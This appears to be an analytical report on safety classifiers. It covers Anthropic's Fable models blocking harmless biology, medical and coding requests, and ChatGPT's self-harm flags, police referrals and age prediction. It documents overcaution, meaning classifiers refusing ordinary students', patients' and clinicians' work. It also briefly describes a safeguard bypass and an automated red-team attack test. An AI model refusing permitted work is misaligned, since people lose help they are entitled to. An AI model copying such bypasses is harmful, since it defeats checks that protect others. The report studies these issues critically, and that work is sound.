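In the announcement, Anthropic doesn't report how often the new classifier misses harmful content, only that it checked that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. If the old classifier produced 100 biology fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful or dual-use requests, an 85% drop would leave 15 fallbacks, which could include all 10 of those requests or only some of them.

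| | Old classifier | New classifier, no added misses | New classifier, four added misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks for harmful or dual-use requests | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Fallbacks for harmless requests | 90 | 5 | 9 |
| Total fallbacks | 100 | 15 | 15 |

Total fallbacks fall by 85% in both cases, so readers can't tell from the total which case is closer to the truth. In the first, the new classifier is better for everyone except those who want the blocked material. In the second, it lets through four in ten of the requests it was meant to stop.

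If the new classifier still catches every harmful or dual-use request that the old one caught, the figure means that those requests were at most 15% of the original biology fallbacks. At least 85% of biology fallbacks in the launch period would then have been for questions that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer two months later.

In August, Anthropic reported an 85% fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it described the same figure as a fall in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two measures would match only in special circumstances, and the August one is more useful for estimating how many interruptions disappeared overall.

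### Opus 5 and the September change to cybersecurity

By August, Claude Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. A more capable fallback makes a false positive less harmful but doesn't change how often one occurs. Opus 5 also gave people an alternative to Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents it as an answer to several complaints about Fable 5, including its frequent fallbacks and refusals on harmless science questions. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model itself rarely refused harmless requests, but that result doesn't cover mistakes by the separate classifiers.

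Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the next change on 1 September. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic said this was because it had made the classifiers more precise and now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for penetration testing or exploits still went to an Opus model.

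Customers had been pressing for this. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, says his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The threat of losing customers gave Anthropic a commercial reason to narrow the boundary, which the export controls had given it a reason to widen. People who might be harmed by a missed attack had no comparable influence, except through the government.

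Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains the new boundary by whether defenders or attackers benefit more. Defenders usually have their own source code, so searching it for flaws mostly helps them. Searching for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that companies distribute, is more often useful to attackers who lack the source. Anthropic therefore continued to block those searches, even though some people have innocent reasons for them.

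The same document contains test results that support treating discovery and exploitation differently. They are for the models without their cybersecurity safeguards.

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: attempts that found a vulnerability | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source software: attempts with the top score for exploitation | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

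The three models were almost equally good at finding vulnerabilities in the first test, and the general public could already use Opus 5 for this. Blocking vulnerability finding on Fable 5.1 would have inconvenienced defenders and withheld little from attackers. The models differed much more in exploitation, so blocking that withheld a capability attackers could not get from Opus 5. The first result also makes the June dispute look stranger, because finding vulnerabilities was a large part of what the Amazon researchers had obtained by their bypass, and two months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic allowed everyone to do it in source code.

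### What the 60% figure includes

Anthropic's summary of the release states that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", partly because the model can now look for vulnerabilities. But the classifier had been meant to block such requests, so a defender whose search was blocked in July had run into the policy, even if the search was harmless. Allowing the search is a policy change, and counting it as an improvement in accuracy makes the classifier seem better than it is. A more detailed statement later in the announcement gives the figure as 60% fewer interventions per session, which avoids this problem but also counts correct flags. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the reduction came from the policy change.

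The comparison also depends on its starting point. Anthropic compares the new rate with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", and the July classifier had increased flags on routine coding. Suppose there were 100 interventions in a given number of sessions at launch and the July classifier raised that to 150. A 60% cut would bring it down to 60, which is only 40% below the launch level.

Anthropic also changed how it used the term "false positive". In June and August, it applied the term to harmless requests that fell inside the safety margin. The September system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", which could exclude harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Under that definition, a company can lower its false positive count by declaring more of its refusals intentional, even if it still refuses the same harmless requests.

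Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was more capable in cybersecurity. This follows from the cost-ratio rule, because a harmful request that the classifier misses can do more damage with a stronger model. In Anthropic's tests on a sample of defensive coding work from earlier Opus models, the Fable 5.1 classifiers blocked much less than Fable 5's had, but more than those on Opus 5 or the cheaper Sonnet 5.

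In that test, a language model labelled which sessions were purely defensive. This lets Anthropic evaluate a lot of real traffic without staff reading private conversations. But, as with Meta's reviewers of Palestinian Arabic, the count would leave out any mistakes the labelling model shares with the classifier.

### The evidence on missed harm

For cybersecurity, Anthropic did publish a recall test. It reports in the September system card that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a set of harmful examples, meaning they reached the maximum the test could measure. The examples come from all the categories Anthropic intends to block. This is better evidence than Anthropic gave in the August biology announcement.

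A saturated test, however, is of limited use for choosing a threshold. If a narrower margin would also catch every example, the test can't show what benefit justifies the wider margin's extra false refusals. A perfect score also doesn't rule out misses in practice, especially when attackers avoid wording that resembles the examples.

Anthropic tested resistance to attackers separately. In one test, an automated attacker could send the protected model up to 400 messages and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the classifier blocked it. Each task had a goal that software could verify, such as encrypting a victim's files, so the test measured whether the attacker achieved something harmful. Anthropic also hired outside testers and found no evidence of a jailbreak that it would rate as critical. That finding covers only the most severe failures and does not show how often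 less serious harmful requests get through, which is the number needed to compare with the false refusals.

### The boundary under Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept the same division in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November. Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to all users, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that the two are the same model and differ only in their safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

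Much of the recent loosening has applied only to approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes an expanded verification programme through which security teams can apply for advanced abilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models. Verification lets Anthropic keep a wide safety margin for the public while restricting professionals less. As a result, two people can send the same harmless request to the same underlying model and get different answers because only one belongs to an organisation Anthropic has vetted.

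## Claude Fable 5: who was blocked by mistake and what it cost them

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the classifiers could still interrupt a small group of users constantly. Suppose they interrupt every session for 4% of users and one session in 200 for everyone else. If all users have the same number of sessions, the average is 4% + (0.96 × 0.5%), or 4.48%. The 4% would never get through a session with the model they chose, and they would have 89% of all the interrupted sessions.

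Outside tests of Fable 5 found strong concentration of this kind in medicine and biology.

### Consumer health questions

*Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on 500 questions from a public collection of health searches. Between 9 and 12 June 2026, the researchers typed each question once into Fable 5's web interface, in a new conversation. Fable 5 passed 243 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 before starting to answer. It started to answer another 21, but the safeguards cut the answers off partway. It answered the remaining 236 in full.

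This result is compatible with Anthropic's average. If each session contained one question and a tenth of all sessions were about health, health questions blocked at this rate would add just under 5 percentage points to the average.

Fable 5 sent Opus 4.8 32 of 36 questions about cancer, 23 of 29 about pregnancy and reproduction, and 34 of 50 about infections, but only 5 of 19 about mental health. By type of question, it sent 63% of those about how serious a condition was or how it would develop, but only 1 of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. For example, it sent "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" to Opus 4.8 but answered "How can I stop heart palpitations?" itself. It also answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus 4.8.

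The study can't show whether the classifier was reacting to vocabulary or subject, because questions about survival name diseases more often than questions about treatment do. Several topics also had fewer than 20 questions, so their exact ranking is unreliable. The overall rate is more reliable. The researchers took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which overrepresented some types, but reweighting the results to match the full collection of 3,173 changed the rate by only about a percentage point.

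Adiniaev and colleagues compared Fable 5 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 95 of the same 500 questions. The two systems mostly declined different questions, and Gemini answered about 90% of those that Fable 5 passed to Opus. When Gemini declined a question, the user got no answer, whereas Fable 5's users could still get one from Opus. So Gemini may have left more people without an answer, even though Fable 5 declined far more questions. The study didn't record whether Opus answered, but other tests suggest that it usually would have.

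### Medical exams and rare diseases

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight sets of medical questions. The tests used each company's API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. Fable 5 refused questions in six of the eight sets, as the table shows. On the four sets without images, the other three models refused between 0% and 0.4% of questions. Fable 5's accuracy score counts only the questions it answered.

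| Test | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5's accuracy when it answered | Opus 4.8's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam), text | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
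| RareBench (rare-disease diagnosis) | 99.4% | too few answers | 27.4% |

Many of the refused questions were easy. Fable 5 failed to score on 258 MedQA questions, 222 of them because it refused, and the three other models all answered 215 of those 258 correctly. Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science, accounted for 92% of the questions Fable 5 refused and 45% of those it answered. A medical student revising physiology was therefore much more likely to meet a refusal than one practising patient management.

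Okonkwo and colleagues found this hard to explain, because Anthropic's example of dangerous biology was designing a virus's shell. They suggested that the refusals might come from a safeguard the company had never described. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic blocked almost all biology at launch, which it confirmed in August. A question about how a receptor works is more obviously about biology than one about which test to order next.

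Only Anthropic's own apps switched automatically from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Okonkwo and colleagues used the API, where all 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5, with no sign that Opus 4.8 had taken over. They treat this, too, as evidence against Anthropic's description of its safeguards, but it was the API's normal behaviour.

A more serious mistake affects the paper's analysis of RareBench, in which a model reads a list of symptoms and suggests ten possible diseases. The paper gives a refusal rate for each of the four collections of cases, attributes these rates to its original prompt, and concludes that the type of disease best explains the refusals. But the original prompt produced 1,115 refusals out of 1,122 cases, while the rates correspond to a total of 1,011 refusals out of 1,115. They match a second run, in which the researchers resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer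 prompt.

| Collection | Cases submitted again | Refused again | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 34 | 6 |
| Total | 1,115 | 1,011 | 104 |

Fable 5 refused nearly everything with the original prompt, so the type of disease could make little difference until the wording changed. After rewording, it answered about half of the HMS cases, and the ones it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. It answered almost none of the RAMEDIS cases, where the refusals were mostly for severe metabolic disorders in children. The paper advises doctors that rewording a request will fail about nine times in ten, which is true on average but not for the HMS cases.

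The original prompt described the model as helping a specialist physician diagnose a rare disease. The plainer prompt mentioned neither the physician nor rare diseases. Stating a medical purpose was not enough to get an answer, and the original wording may even have made a refusal more likely. But the researchers did not repeat the original prompt as a check, so some of the 104 cases may have got through by chance.

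### Benchmarks and school exams

Organisations that rank AI models ran into the same safeguards in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. The rate depends heavily on how much science a test contains.

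Vals AI published two versions of Fable 5's scores. On the graduate-level questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and Opus must have answered at least that many correctly. Fable 5 ranked second among all models with Opus's answers included and 94th without them. Neither version measures how well Fable 5 would score without its classifiers.

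A much smaller test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight school and university subjects. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
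| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The report has no named author and used only 15 questions per subject. Its most striking result is that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The overall block rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester picked. The report is still useful as a rough check because the heavy blocking of basic biology agrees with the MedQA results.

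The zero for computer security seems to conflict with Vals AI's report that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. The exam questions tested knowledge of concepts, while Anthropic aimed its cybersecurity classifier at offensive techniques, so the two tests probably used very different material.

### Evidence from after the August update

All of these tests predate the August retraining, which Anthropic credits with reducing biology fallbacks by about 85%. If that reduction applied evenly to the 500 health questions, about 36 of them would now trigger a fallback instead of 243. The actual number could be lower, since Anthropic aimed the change at everyday health questions and continued to block professional research. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest running the same questions on the newer version, which would show how many patient questions still trigger a fallback.

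Later test results give a rough idea of how much the safeguards still reduce performance, because Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. In November, it reported scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on a related test of scientific computing, a difference too small to distinguish from random variation.

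Both results come from the developer, and neither covers health questions. They also can't be read as rates of false refusals, because Anthropic may intend to block some of the interrupted tasks.

### A visible fallback and a plain refusal

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company's apps label a fallback answer with the Opus model that wrote it and keep the conversation on Opus until the user switches back. One false positive can therefore leave a weaker model answering every later message, even on unrelated subjects. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

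The user may not have written the text that caused the flag. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories. Someone who asks for a summary of a folder could lose access to Fable 5 because of one document about a virus.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal as a successful response, with a code that marks it as a refusal and often no text. A program that checks only for errors could therefore show its user a blank answer. Developers can turn on automatic fallback to another model with one setting, but if that model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

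Adiniaev and colleagues consider an answer cut off partway the more worrying outcome for health questions, because the reader may see a claim without the qualification that would have followed. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial answer, but a patient who has been reading it on screen can't easily disregard it.

Ordinary software can also trigger the classifier that blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, for example by requesting a "reasoning" field in a structured answer or a running log of the model's thoughts. These refusals have no recommended fallback, so the developer has to find and change the wording that triggered the refusal.

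### What each group lost

Patients and students using the apps usually lost little. Opus 4.8 got 95.0% of MedQA right, against 96.6% for Fable 5 on the questions it answered. The two models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but Opus was clearly good enough for a student revising basic physiology. Patients whose answers stopped partway lost more, as did users of health apps whose developers had not set up a fallback.

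Clinicians had more to lose because their questions are harder. On the specialist exam, Fable 5 outscored Opus 4.8 by about 13 points on text and 18 on images, a substantial difference for a doctor with a puzzling case. Fable 5 refused nearly all the rare-disease cases, while Opus included the correct diagnosis among its ten suggestions 57% of the time. A hospital whose software used Fable 5 without a fallback would have received almost no suggestions for those cases.

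Professional biologists lost the most, and the August update did little for them. On 27 August, Anthropic offered scientists up to $50,000 of free use per project, but said researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only Opus-class models for that work. Its September results give an idea of what they were missing. Nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 biological targets worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15%. Fable 5.1's safeguards send such work to Opus.

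Security defenders also get a weaker substitute than other users. Anthropic's help page lists Opus 5 as the fallback for biology and AI development, but the older Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Opus has its own safeguards, so it can also refuse a defender's request. Security teams can, however, apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for fewer restrictions.

AI researchers have no equivalent programme. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restrictions on AI development. In a post that Fortune (2026) quotes, he argued that the lab with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access. On that view, blocking outside researchers protects the leader's advantage without slowing the leader down. But his proposal doesn't address Anthropic's concern about outsiders with weaker safeguards.

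Developers of agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times, can lose much more than one answer to a single mistaken block. The 120-question test ran through Claude Code, and each block came back as an error. According to its report, when one agent delegates work to others, a single such error can halt the whole job. An overnight analysis of medical papers could stop at the first abstract that the classifier flags, even if the developer never asked a question about biology.

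### Paying for blocked requests

Anthropic also charges users for some blocked requests. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, Anthropic charges for the request and any text already written, whatever the category. Since September 2026, it has also charged for requests blocked before the model writes anything, but only in certain categories.

| Reason for the block | Fallback in Anthropic's apps | Charge if blocked before any answer |
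|---|---|---|
| Biology | Opus 5 | yes |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 | yes |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | none | yes |
| Cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | no |

Anthropic's reason is that attackers who probe the safeguards with huge numbers of requests should have to pay for them. It chose the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, which suggests that mistakes were more common in cybersecurity.

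The charge depends on the length of the request. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked 1,000-token question costs the sender one cent. An agent working through a long document might send 100,000 tokens per request, and each blocked request would cost a dollar if none of the text was in Anthropic's discounted cache. A legitimate user with a long document can therefore pay 100 times as much per refusal as an attacker testing short prompts. If the developer has enabled fallback, the answer from Opus costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit for processing the conversation again.

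Anthropic's help page cites low false positive rates as evidence for its choice of categories, while its developer documentation cites low volumes of false positives. Both could be low even if the classifier often blocked biologists by mistake, because biologists send a small share of all requests. Anthropic also blocks professional biology on purpose. Under the definition in its September system card, a harmless drug-design request that the policy covers may not count as a false positive, even though blocking it harms the biologist.

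The charges are also hard to track. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes an evaluation tool that estimates spending. When a fallback model answers, the response doesn't show which earlier refusals were billable, so the tool leaves them out of its estimate. A tester working on biology questions can therefore spend more than the tool estimates.

### Anthropic's defence of the launch

Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had expected the biology safeguards to frustrate legitimate users. It argued in its defence that waiting for better classifiers would have denied everyone the model.

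This argument is strong where fallback works. If Anthropic had delayed the launch, the best model available to a biologist using the Claude app would have been Opus 4.8. After the launch, the biologist still got answers from Opus 4.8, and everyone else got a better model. The argument is weaker for people whose answers stopped partway and for developers whose software broke, although developers could have kept using Opus until the safeguards improved.

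Launching early also brought less benefit than Anthropic could have foreseen in June, because export controls meant Fable 5 was available for only four days that month and then not again until 1 July. If Anthropic had waited for the improved biology classifier, which it announced on 7 August, other users would have lost about six weeks of access. That is still a considerable loss for a very large number of people, and it probably outweighs what most patients and students lost by getting answers from Opus instead.

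However, Anthropic compares the launch only with a long delay. Before the launch, it could have retrained the classifier to stop blocking two obvious groups of harmless requests, school lessons and common medical questions. This partial fix might have delayed the model much less than a full one. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether it considered this.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

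The argument about delay is weaker for professional biologists, who were still waiting for access after other users had received two improved versions of Fable. Anthropic offers them the Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets approved participants use Mythos with safeguards that allow professional life sciences research and development. The restrictions in other areas, such as cybersecurity, still apply.

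Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August and now invites life science researchers to apply. It is unclear whether someone without an institution can qualify. The September announcement refers to vetted individuals as well as organisations, but the sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, tells applicants that they will hear more if their organisation may be eligible. OpenAI's programme explicitly requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Under either system, a doctoral student might get access through a laboratory, but an independent researcher or a parent investigating a child's rare disease would find it much harder.

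The terms may also exclude some institutions that pass the vetting. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' requests and answers for 30 days by default to monitor them for misuse. A hospital or drug company may have promised patients or partners that no outside firm will store their data. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers can keep any existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing, but Anthropic doesn't mention the same exception for life scientists.

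## ChatGPT's self-harm flags and age prediction

Most complaints about Fable 5's classifiers came from people whose harmless requests were blocked. OpenAI has faced the opposite complaint about ChatGPT, that its systems repeatedly detected a teenager's distress but never intervened.

### The scores in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image, and they give these counts for self-harm.

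| Alleged result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with more than 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with more than 90% confidence | 23 |

The lawyers also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that the system never stopped a conversation.

These are allegations, not a court's findings. The lawyers present the scores as records from OpenAI's own systems, but they attribute one score to the moderation endpoint that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Some scores may therefore come from running the messages through that service later.

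In November 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company added that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot. Both accounts of the safeguards could be true, because the main model may often have recommended help while the classifier's flags led to no further action.

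If the counts are right, 196 of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system was flagging at fairly low scores. Lowering the flagging threshold would not have helped much if flags led to no action. Even a rule to act only on scores above 90% would have applied 23 times.

The lawyers for Raine's parents describe the last photograph he uploaded as clear evidence of immediate danger, but say it scored 0% for self-harm. At that score, no usable threshold would have caught it. A classifier that considered the photograph together with the earlier conversations might have, and the lawyers argue that OpenAI had the technology to do this.

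They also quote a claim in OpenAI's documentation of up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a poor measure for something this rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate on those messages overall.

### Detection and intervention

A detection threshold determines when the system records a flag, and an intervention threshold determines when a person or an automated system acts on that flag. A company can set a detection threshold without setting an intervention threshold, and the Raines allege that OpenAI did this.

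Each response to a self-harm flag needs its own threshold, just as fallback and account closures do. ChatGPT should show a helpline number at a much lower score than OpenAI would need before sending police to someone's home, because a mistaken visit could frighten or endanger that person.

The Raines' lawyers point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI could have stopped conversations about suicide too. But ending such a conversation may leave a person in crisis alone, so it can do harm even when the classifier is right. The short version of the cost-ratio rule doesn't account for this harm. The better comparison is with responses that keep the conversation going, such as human review or alerting a parent.

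Human review has to be selective. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, far too many for what OpenAI calls a "small team" of reviewers.

Counting flags per user is one way to choose whom to review. If each flag had only a 30% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, the chance that 20 flags in a week were all wrong would be less than one in 1,000. As with OpenAI's cybersecurity strikes, counting helps less against systematic mistakes, such as 20 flags on a novelist writing about a suicide. A reviewer who read the conversation would probably spot these quickly.

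### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was "tuning those thresholds". OpenAI also warned that the model's safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. At that time, the company described human review only for users planning to harm others. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

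OpenAI has since added several responses, and it has published a criterion for most of them.

| Response | Published criterion | Does a person review the case first? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the conversation to a safer model | the conversation is "sensitive" | not mentioned |
| Alert a teenager's parent | "signs of acute distress" | yes |
| Alert a contact chosen by an adult user | talk of self-harm that indicates "a serious safety concern" | yes, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target |
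| Tell the police about a threat to others | "imminent and credible risk" | yes |

The announcements give no error rate for any of these decisions. For rerouting, OpenAI instead measures how well its models answer. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated tests rated the October 2025 version of GPT-5 as following the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. These scores don't measure how often the system fails to reroute someone in danger, or reroutes someone who is not.

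Even a published error rate would depend on who labelled the cases. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular answers were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) comes closest to stating how the company weighs false alarms against missed crises. OpenAI would rather sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger than stay silent, but it doesn't say how many false alarms are acceptable. Parents receive a notification without the conversation, which limits the loss of privacy. A false alarm could still do serious harm to a teenager with a hostile or violent parent.

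Alerts also reach only parents whose accounts are linked to their child's. The teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, but the parent is notified if they do. Teenagers who don't trust their parents are probably the least likely to accept, so the system may miss some of the most isolated.

In September 2025, OpenAI was still working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager. It gave the example of an imminent threat to life when it couldn't reach a parent. By April 2026, its published policy was for ChatGPT to urge users in the most serious cases to seek emergency help themselves.

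OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that alerts a friend or relative. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. The people most exposed to false alarms have therefore agreed to the risk and can withdraw at any time, but the feature does nothing for adults who never turn it on.

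A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced improvements in recognising risk that develops over time. These changes address the weakness the Raines' lawyers identified in scoring each message separately.

### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for telling the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that had broken its usage policy. Human reviewers assessed the account, and OpenAI banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

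O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had made no referral because it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for one. The classifier and the threshold for human review had both worked, so the dispute is about the much higher threshold for calling the police.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time for the company to treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered the account today. That tests the new criteria on only one case, whose outcome was already known, and the letter includes no estimate of how many other people OpenAI would refer to the police. If 1,000 accounts looked equally worrying and one owner would go on to kill, referring them all would mean 999 unnecessary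 referrals to prevent one attack, assuming the police could stop it.

Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. It is harder to defend if the police make armed visits instead of phone calls, or if the real number is 100,000.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI worked on the new criteria several months before the letter, and so before the shooting. If the looser criteria were in force by the time of the shooting, OpenAI did not apply them to the shooter's account, which it had already closed under the old criteria. A company that lowers a threshold for serious harm needs to recheck its earlier decisions. The ban also did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

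British Columbia gives a more damaging account of the decision. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that the province's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and the company's leaders refused. If so, management overruled the people closest to the evidence, who thought the case was serious enough to report. No court has tested this claim. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has also refused to hand over the conversations, so the public can't judge whether they met the criterion.

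There are serious objections to referring more users to the police. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced, according to Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, questions how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Al-Sibai describes how users were already angry in August 2025, when they learned that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report them. If people stop confiding in ChatGPT because they fear the police, the classifier will have fewer warning signs to detect.

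Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, favours transparency over more referrals to the police, but OpenAI could do both. If it published how many people it reported and how many of those reports the police considered justified, outsiders could begin to judge whether the new threshold is too low.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

Some of ChatGPT's protections are stronger for minors. To apply them, OpenAI began rolling out a model in January 2026 that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, including the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model may also consider the general topics a user discusses. The model can override the date of birth given at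 sign-up.

When the model predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI applies the same restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age or lacks information, because it considers mistakenly restricting an adult safer than failing to restrict a minor. New users may be especially likely to face these restrictions, since OpenAI has little evidence of their behaviour to judge their age by.

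An adult placed in teen mode can keep using ChatGPT with restrictions or prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Some adults still object to giving a company a selfie or passport to correct someone else's mistake, as TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports.

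The only widely reported error rate concerns minors. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the age-prediction system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. Together, those figures would mean that the system treated about 12 million minors as adults. Briefly's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes the 12% as the rate "at one point", so it may have changed.

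The mistakes mattered more because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations, though it later postponed the launch indefinitely. The reports don't include the number of adults the system mistook for minors, so it's unclear whether a lower threshold could have reduced the 12% without restricting many adults.

### Two thresholds for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, 100 of them minors, and the system gives each person a calibrated probability of being under 18. The company can switch on teen mode for everyone with a probability of at least 20%, or only for those at 50% or above. In this example, the 20% threshold misses 12% of minors, which matches the reported rate. The other figures are invented.

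| | 20% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Minors in teen mode | 88 | 70 |
| Minors treated as adults | 12 | 30 |
| Adults in teen mode | 75 | 20 |
| Adults treated as adults | 825 | 880 |

The lower threshold protects 18 more minors and restricts 55 more adults, or about three adults for each additional minor. Under the cost-ratio rule, a company that chooses 20% treats a missed minor as four times as bad as a restricted adult, while one that chooses 50% treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

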